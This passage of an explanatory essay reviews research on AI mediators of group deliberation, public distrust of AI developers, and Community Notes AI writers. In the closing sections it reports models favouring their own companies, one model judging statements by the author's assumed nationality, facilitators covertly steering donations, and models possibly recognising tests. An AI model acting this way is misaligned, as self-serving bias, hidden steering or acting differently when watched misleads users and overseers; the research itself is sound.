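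When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share expecting good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. On the original seven-point scales, the drops were 0.30 and 0.29 points, or about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, both conventionally considered small. Even so, the drop in interest means an organiser would lose about one potential volunteer in six.

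Stated interest doesn't perfectly predict who would show up. Because each respondent saw both AI and human versions, some probably guessed what the researchers were comparing, which could have widened the gap. The descriptions named no company, so the penalty is for AI in general.

The penalty varied with people's views of AI, but not measurably with their attitudes to technology in general. The table shows the penalty on interest in taking part, calculated from the paper's estimates, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each trait, with the other traits held at their averages.

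| Trait | Penalty if the trait is low (points out of 7) | Penalty if the trait is high |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as risky for society | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Sees AI as beneficial for society | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Thinks AI could have human qualities, such as a sense of humour | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Uses AI at work or at home | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Experience with AI mattered least and had no measurable effect on the quality people expected. This is a reason to doubt that the penalty will disappear just because more people use chatbots.

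Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest at least once to explain why, and used a language model to sort the answers. Distrust or fear of AI came up in 45% of the answers, and 13% of respondents preferred dealing with humans. In an earlier draft, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that people were especially wary of letting AI summarise and organise arguments, the tasks researchers think it does best. People rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

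The people who stay away will not be a random sample. If an AI-run assembly on AI regulation loses mostly people who see AI as dangerous, the remaining participants could widely endorse its statement even though many critics are missing.

### After people have used one

People who have taken part in an AI-run discussion tend to be more positive. Tessler and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Gelauff and colleagues (2023) of an online platform for deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue before answering questions on it. Participants rated discussions with an AI facilitator as highly as those with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. The facilitator mostly manages the conversation and makes sure that everyone gets to speak, which may be easier to accept than a machine that writes the group's position.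 Even so, participants surveyed after the Habermas Machine sessions usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

These results don't contradict the German survey. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest in their draft that using AI may make people more supportive of it, and their respondents had only read about it. Alternatively, people who dislike the idea of an AI facilitator may be less likely to attend a discussion that uses one and rate it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could invite people to a real discussion, tell a random half that AI will facilitate it, record who turns up and survey everyone who does.

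High ratings can also be misleading. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied live group chats in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation between three charities. The money was real ($7,200 in total), and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people took part in rounds with either of two kinds of AI facilitator and in rounds with none.

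The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. Neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share that went to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened, so trust in a mediator is poor evidence that the mediator is neutral. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory and covered nine charities, so some of the shifts may be due to chance. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have steered the groups less.

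People's acceptance of an AI's message may also depend on whose views it conveys. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a Korean experiment in which 96 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI passed on the junior's views anonymously. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed non-human, and the juniors felt ignored and less safe speaking up. When the AI instead posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. Neither version changed many decisions, and 80% went the seniors' way across all conditions. With only 24 groups, these findings are tentative, but they suggest that using AI to protect people's identities can lead others to discount arguments they might have taken seriously from a colleague.

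*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a similar reluctance in groups of people and AI agents working towards a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, though the gap shrank when AI agents made up most of the group. The comparison relies on people's guesses about their partners, so part of the gap may come from whatever made a partner seem like an AI.

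In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), however, discussions with a bot covered a wider range of arguments even when participants knew that it was an AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot checked the conversation against a list of experts' arguments about AI in healthcare. It then posted one that nobody had raised, beginning "Have you considered".

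Fulay and colleagues studied a harder case, in which all participants faced decisions that went against their own preferences. An AI interviewed people about their experiences with a policy issue, and the researchers displayed these experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. People who explored the display found the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood others' perspectives better. As on Polis, most of what participants read came from other people.

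### The objection to aiming at agreement

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal, however good its statements are. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that its design overemphasizes agreement and keeps participants in private, where they do little except produce and rate opinions. Others object to the lack of contact between people. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

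The Habermas Machine's name is open to dispute. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. On Volpe's reading, people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion.

A statement that a group signs can leave out the disagreements that remain. Suppose Colin and Jean oppose votes at 16 because they think teenagers are too easily led. Statement C lets them accept a local trial without anyone answering that concern. A council that sees only the agreed text may not know that the group still disagrees.

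In the 2026 paper, the builders reply that common ground is not the same as consensus. In linguistics, where they got the term, it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A mediator could therefore write that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which would give the next discussion an agenda. People could also accept an outcome because the process was fair while still disagreeing with it. The builders see the statements as proposals for people to amend or reject, and think the machine shouldn't make binding policy. Revel and Pénigaud also oppose binding uses, and compare such statements to a compass, which helps a group find its direction but doesn't fix its route.

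This is a partial answer, because it describes what a mediator could do. DeepMind trained the mediator in the 2024 experiments to write statements people would endorse, and its statements expressed the group's shared beliefs. A version that set out disagreements might get lower ratings but be more useful to a council. Its developers warn that, with very large groups, optimising for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more steps. Residents could check the text at every step.

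Zaghouani would instead require each statement to list the conflicts that remain and link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test whether a participant's opinion shaped a clause, the system would regenerate the statement without that opinion and check whether the clause still appeared. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round. Zaghouani hasn't tested the design with users, but it would give people who distrust a mediator something to check besides its reputation.

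The 2026 paper's open questions include whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether the machine could earn enough trust to "withstand political contestation". The 2024 experiments can't answer either, because the researchers screened the discussion questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, no public decision depended on the outcome, and no party had a reason to attack the machine or the company behind it.

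### When the model can see who wrote what

Attribution labels also affect how language models rate text, which matters if a mediator is given the source of each opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, or an AI model.

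With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. On international politics, it fell most for DeepSeek, the Chinese model, by 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant. The direction of the effect varied by topic, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label.

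DeepSeek's explanations show how this can happen. It gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek marked the text down for not fitting the views it expected of the author, whereas a reader might sensibly use an author's nationality to judge a claim they can't check.

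A mediator that did the same could misjudge what a member of the group wants. In the voting-age example, Priya's predicted ranking is C, A, B. Suppose her opinion mentions her background, and the prediction model wrongly infers from it that she would put A ahead of C. A then beats C by 3 to 2 and also beats B, so one wrong prediction changes which statement wins the simulated election. The group's real vote gives some protection, but people can vote only for the statements that the mediator shows them.

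This is a reason to test mediators, but it isn't evidence that the Habermas Machine has this flaw. Germani and Spitale asked models whether they agreed with statements, which is a different task from predicting how a person would rank them. They also tested general-purpose models that are now old. Researchers could easily test a mediator directly by giving it the same opinions twice, with the names and nationalities swapped, and comparing the winning statements. They could also swap party affiliations, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift their answers towards the declared politics of the person asking.

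Hiding names from the model would remove only some of the cues. The 2026 paper notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. People also often mention who they are because it is part of their argument. For example, a nurse might give her night shifts as a reason in an opinion on the retirement age, and a mediator that deleted this would represent her less well.

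## Whether a developer seen as partisan can supply the mediator

An AI mediator could draft fair statements and still fail because one side distrusts the company that built it. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. A mediator works only if the opposing sides accept its result as fair.
2. Whether they accept it depends on who they think made the mediator.
3. People increasingly associate AI developers with one political side.
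4. No design breaks the link between the maker's reputation and the reception of the result.

If all four are true, a developer that Democrats or Republicans distrust can't supply a mediator to both parties. The first three are partly true. The fourth looks weakest, but the best evidence against it comes from a system that corrects social media posts, which is easier than drafting a statement for people to sign.

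### How far the first three premises hold

Opposing sides have to accept the result, but they may not need a neutral mediator. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on conflicts in which an "insider-partial" mediator, someone with close ties to the dispute, sometimes succeeds. For example, an elder related to one of two feuding families may do better than a stranger because both families know him. An AI company has no such ties, so this exception probably won't help it much.

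How much acceptance a mediator needs also depends on how its statement is used. A council that treats the statement as a draft can tolerate some suspicion. If the statement settles the matter, the people who lose have to accept it too. Fulay and colleagues' experiment on unwelcome decisions showed that this is possible.

Stray and colleagues found that many AI answers on divisive issues can win approval from both sides. They asked 7,434 people to state their own positions on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and then rate AI answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 from that side and under 0.5 from the other. Answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals.

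Balance lowered approval much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides. No developer can build a mediator that wins over someone who objects to compromise itself.

Since those participants didn't know the maker, the study leaves the second premise open. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing it in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a decision about whether a social media post was harmfully misleading, and to rate the legitimacy of the decision-maker on a seven-point scale. Panels of experts in the subject averaged about 4.2, a computer algorithm 3.0, and the head of the social media company 2.8, the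 same as a coin flip. So people do care who makes a decision, even when they disagree with it.

No published experiment appears to have varied the named developer of a deliberation tool. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured the AI penalty by comparing AI with human organisers, and named no company. The closest evidence on names is mixed. Grok's name split responses to fact-checks along party lines, while a chatbot presented as Chinese persuaded Americans about as well as one presented as American.

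A mediator also differs from a fact-checker in that participants can check part of its work. Colin, from the invented group discussing the voting age, can see whether the revised statement answers his objection, but he has to trust that the mediator didn't discard a compromise he would have liked better.

To test the second premise, researchers could give Republicans and Democrats the same mediated statement under two developers' names. They would measure whether people endorse it, accept it when it goes against them, and would sign up for the next session. With n people in each of the four groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a polarised response of 2.80 × √(4 ÷ n) standard deviations. Detecting a response of 0.2 standard deviations would take 784 people per group, or 3,136 in all. It would take more if people deliberated together, because they would influence one another's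 responses.

The third premise is true of Grok and less clearly true of the other developers. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, but in early 2026 most Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic. People's choices may be more revealing than their answers to pollsters. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were likelier than Democrats to pick Grok and Democrats were likelier to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. Of the participants, 71% went back to a model they had preferred before.

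Low public awareness of the developer is also poor protection in a real dispute, because anyone who dislikes where a consultation is heading has a reason to publicise who made the mediator and whom its executives give money to. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, claims of partisan bias reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by about a quarter. A campaign against a mediator could make similar claims to people who had never heard of its developer.

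### When one side stays away

A developer seen as partisan could skew the result before anyone reads a statement, by affecting who takes part. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people from each side of an issue, and the mediator's statement needs two-thirds support to pass. If 100 come from each side, and 90% of side A and 30% of side B support the statement, it fails with 60% overall. If side B distrusts the developer and only 50 of its members come, the same statement passes with 70%, even if the level of support within each side is unchanged.

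| Who takes part | Supporters | Overall support | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A, 100 from B | 90 + 30 = 120 of 200 | 60% | No |
| 100 from A, 50 from B | 90 + 15 = 105 of 150 | 70% | Yes |
| 100 from A, 50 from B, where everyone missing from B opposed the statement | 90 + 30 = 120 of 150 | 80% | Yes |

The statement passes if fewer than 64 people come from side B. The general AI penalty, a loss of about one potential volunteer in six, wouldn't be enough to cause this. If only side B lost that share, 84 people would still come from it and support would be 63%. If both sides did, support would stay at 60%. The developer's name would have to put off more than twice as many people, all from side B, and nobody has measured whether it does.

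An organiser can correct for one side having too few participants by counting each side as half of the total, but this can't account for opinions that no participant holds. In the second row, support is then (90% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 60%, and the statement fails as it should. In the third row, 30 of the 50 people from side B support the statement, so the corrected figure is 75%.

The third row is more worrying, because people who distrust a developer may also be the least willing to compromise. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone they invite a question about the issue before mentioning the mediator, then comparing the answers of those who came with the answers of those who didn't.

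### Hiding the maker's name, or disclosing it

The simplest remedy is to leave the developer's name off the output, which the EU's labelling rules allow. This worked in the study by Stray and colleagues, where participants didn't see the developer's name and so couldn't react to it.

Hiding which company's model wrote a text has become harder. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and op-eds. They then showed five models one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

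One curious participant is enough to expose a hidden developer name. If each of 100 participants independently has a 2% chance of pasting the statement into a chatbot and asking about it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The organiser would then have to explain why they hid the name, and some people would probably find hiding it more suspicious than the name itself.

The detectors did much worse with the other eight companies, naming the right one at most 35% of the time. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Detectors also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 to OpenAI, so a Republican who checked a statement from xAI's model might blame OpenAI for it. One possible reason for these mistakes is that some companies train models on the output of others. Joint statements may be even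 harder to identify than the texts in this test, because they are often short and participants help to revise them.

An organiser who expects people to find out who developed the mediator could name the developer from the start. How much this reduces acceptance probably depends on what else the organiser says. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general note that no AI is perfectly neutral barely reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect, whereas claims of partisan slant reduced it more. Saying "this company built the mediator" may do little harm, but an honest line such as "this model leaned left in tests" is close to the claims that made ChatGPT less persuasive. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT was arguing against the participants and a mediator isn't supposed to argue.

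Disclosure could also give people something to check. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the mediator predicted they would rank the candidate statements, so that they can correct any mistakes. This would help Colin with the part he has to take on trust, but it would not help with people who decline the invitation when they see the company's name on it.

### Changing who runs the model

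A public body could run the mediator on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders could then run the same model on the same opinions and look for bias. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries including the United States, China and India, found that people generally prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. But people who want governments to make the rules for AI may still object to a government agency writing down their opinions for them.

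Many people also see their government as the other side, as Israeli hawks did under a dovish one. In the United States, the Trump administration has its own definition of neutral AI. Open-weight models still come from companies. The four in the main comparison by Desai and colleagues are all Chinese, so an American agency that picked one would replace concerns about the developer's party with concerns about its country. The agency might not need the strongest model, however, since the Habermas Machine uses a small one to predict people's rankings.

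Using several companies' models would stop any one developer from controlling the text. Each model could contribute unlabelled candidates to the simulated election, and the group would vote on the winners. This protects against a bias that only one model has, but the models share some biases. In the study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives rated the ordinary answers of GPT, Llama, Gemini, Claude and Grok lower than liberals did, by 0.01 to 0.12 depending on the model. The average gap was about 0.07. Telling one model to give each side a paragraph reduced the gap to 0.01, so the instructions mattered more than the mix of companies.

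Letting each side choose its own AI would give everyone a tool they trust. As in a negotiation, each side's model could draft statements, and the whole group could vote on them. But people might lose trust in their own side's model if it proposed a compromise. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, trust in AI fell most when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with them.

Another danger is that models may diverge politically over time if companies train them on feedback from their own users. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two models gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties are far apart, depending on the model family. The researchers chose the 90% split as a stress test, and real audiences are much less lopsided.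 In a smaller experiment with one model, training both copies on the same mixed feedback cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. Letting people choose between models may therefore do little harm if developers pool feedback, but a company that wants loyal customers has little reason to do so.

Joint oversight would put people from both sides in charge of the mediator, with the power to inspect its instructions, test it and stop it. Martel and colleagues found that people rated a basic panel of ordinary people as less legitimate than an expert panel. Ratings rose when the panel was politically balanced or nationally representative, had more members, required them to pass a test of news knowledge, or had them discuss cases together. The best lay panels were rated about as legitimate as experts. That matters here because Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, while large, qualified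 panels that held discussions gained legitimacy across the political spectrum.

An earlier experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), is less encouraging. It surveyed only about 100 Facebook users, who strongly preferred expert panels, and 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views. Both experiments also asked about panels that decide cases themselves. An oversight board is less directly involved, and people may not know or care that it exists when they read a statement they dislike.

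### Requiring approval from both sides

The last remedy is to ignore who wrote the statement and accept it only if enough people on each side approve. In the turnout example, the statement has 30% support on side B whether 100 or 50 of its members come, so it fails any rule that requires a majority on both sides. But if the absent members are all opponents of the statement, support among those present rises to 60% and the statement passes.

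Community Notes on X has used a more refined version of this rule for years. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, describes how it works. People rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

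The software infers each rater's viewpoint from who tends to agree with whom, without data on which party the rater supports. In practice, these viewpoints match political leanings, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough, and support that a rater's viewpoint can explain goes into the last term and doesn't count toward that score.

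Suppose 80 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone. One note has a helpfulness of 0.5 and no slant, so all 100 people rate it 0.7. Another has a helpfulness of 0.26 and a slant of 0.4, so the right-leaning raters give it 0.86 and the left-leaning raters give it 0.06. Both notes have an average rating of 0.70, but the rule gives the first nearly twice the score of the second.

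### AI-written notes on X

X lets outside developers submit notes written by AI, and human raters decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the first field evaluation of such notes. For three months from November 2025, Li and Bakker's system used Grok to look for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The system produced 1,614 notes, and X marked them all as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

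On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, which may be chance. Among critical ratings, people were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3% for human notes) and more likely to call them unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

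Even so, X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected about half as many ratings. X's scoring rule gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). The shares of AI and human notes that would have appeared did not differ significantly.

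R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. Over seven months, X showed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, and the gap was wider for political notes (15.8% versus 5.7%). The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference, since AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write a note on any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded 18% of the time, about twice their usual rate.

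Their system was an academic project, and X's own system is a better test of a developer seen as partisan. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe an AI writer built on two versions of Grok. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, so they are reporting on their own product. In June 2026 this writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. Naming Grok split Republicans and Democrats in the fact-checking experiment, yet the writer's notes regularly won approval from people who usually disagree.

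This is the strongest evidence against the fourth premise, but raters don't see Grok's name, only a line of purple text saying that AI generated the note. The result therefore shows that withholding the name and requiring approval from both sides work in combination, but not whether requiring approval would work if raters saw the name. X could test this by showing the name to a random half of raters and comparing how left-leaning raters in each half rate the notes.

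A mediator would also face a harder task, because a joint statement asks people to support a policy, whereas a note makes one factual claim with a source. Note raters are volunteers who chose to be on X, so the left-leaning raters don't include anyone who left because of Musk, just as the third row of the turnout table doesn't include side B's opponents.

The rule itself has costs:

- It blocks most corrections. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding by De and colleagues that X never showed a note on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed one.
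- It may favour easy subjects. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in different languages, rules of this kind put topics on which users can agree ahead of facts that are true but contentious. X's writer learns from past ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, so it could learn to avoid such facts.
- It assumes that the main disagreement runs from left to right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the share that X showed fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along the second line grew.

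The last drawback matters a lot for mediators, because someone has to decide whose approval counts. In a debate about lowering the voting age to 16, the sides might be young and old people rather than Republicans and Democrats. An organiser who measured approval only by party could announce that both sides agreed even though most teenagers or most pensioners rejected the statement.

Requiring approval from both sides also doesn't determine who writes the text. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Raters can reject any note, but they can approve only what someone has written. A mediator similarly limits its group's options when it chooses which compromises to draft.

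### When the topic is AI itself

If a government holds an assembly on whether AI companies should be liable for harm their models cause, any developer that supplies the mediator has a financial stake in the outcome. This conflict of interest doesn't depend on party politics, and there is already evidence of it in the models' answers.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them. The 25 prompts included questions about whether a story was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each response was, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably models responded to their own company's scandals, adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score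 of 0 means no special treatment, and a score of 1 would mean that the models were entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

| Company | Favouritism towards its own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. In one case, a user showed Grok an article about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked how to change their behaviour towards xAI. Grok answered that no changes were needed.

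Finke and Casper can't say why models favour the companies that made them. A company might train its models to do so deliberately, or do it by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. The habit could also develop in a model without anyone intending it. At all four companies with significant results, the newest model showed the least favouritism. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. At least 23 responses from two Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them.

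These scores come from discussions of news stories, whereas a mediator drafts statements from other people's opinions, which may leave less room for loyalty. But a small bias could still matter if it determines which candidate statements reach the group.

Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company on political subjects, or no AI at all. For an assembly on AI, using no AI looks safer. Their method compares each company's models with its rivals', so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. If every model were equally lenient towards the AI industry, every company would score 0. A mediator built from seven companies' models might treat OpenAI and Google fairly and still be biased towards the industry on how strictly to regulate it.
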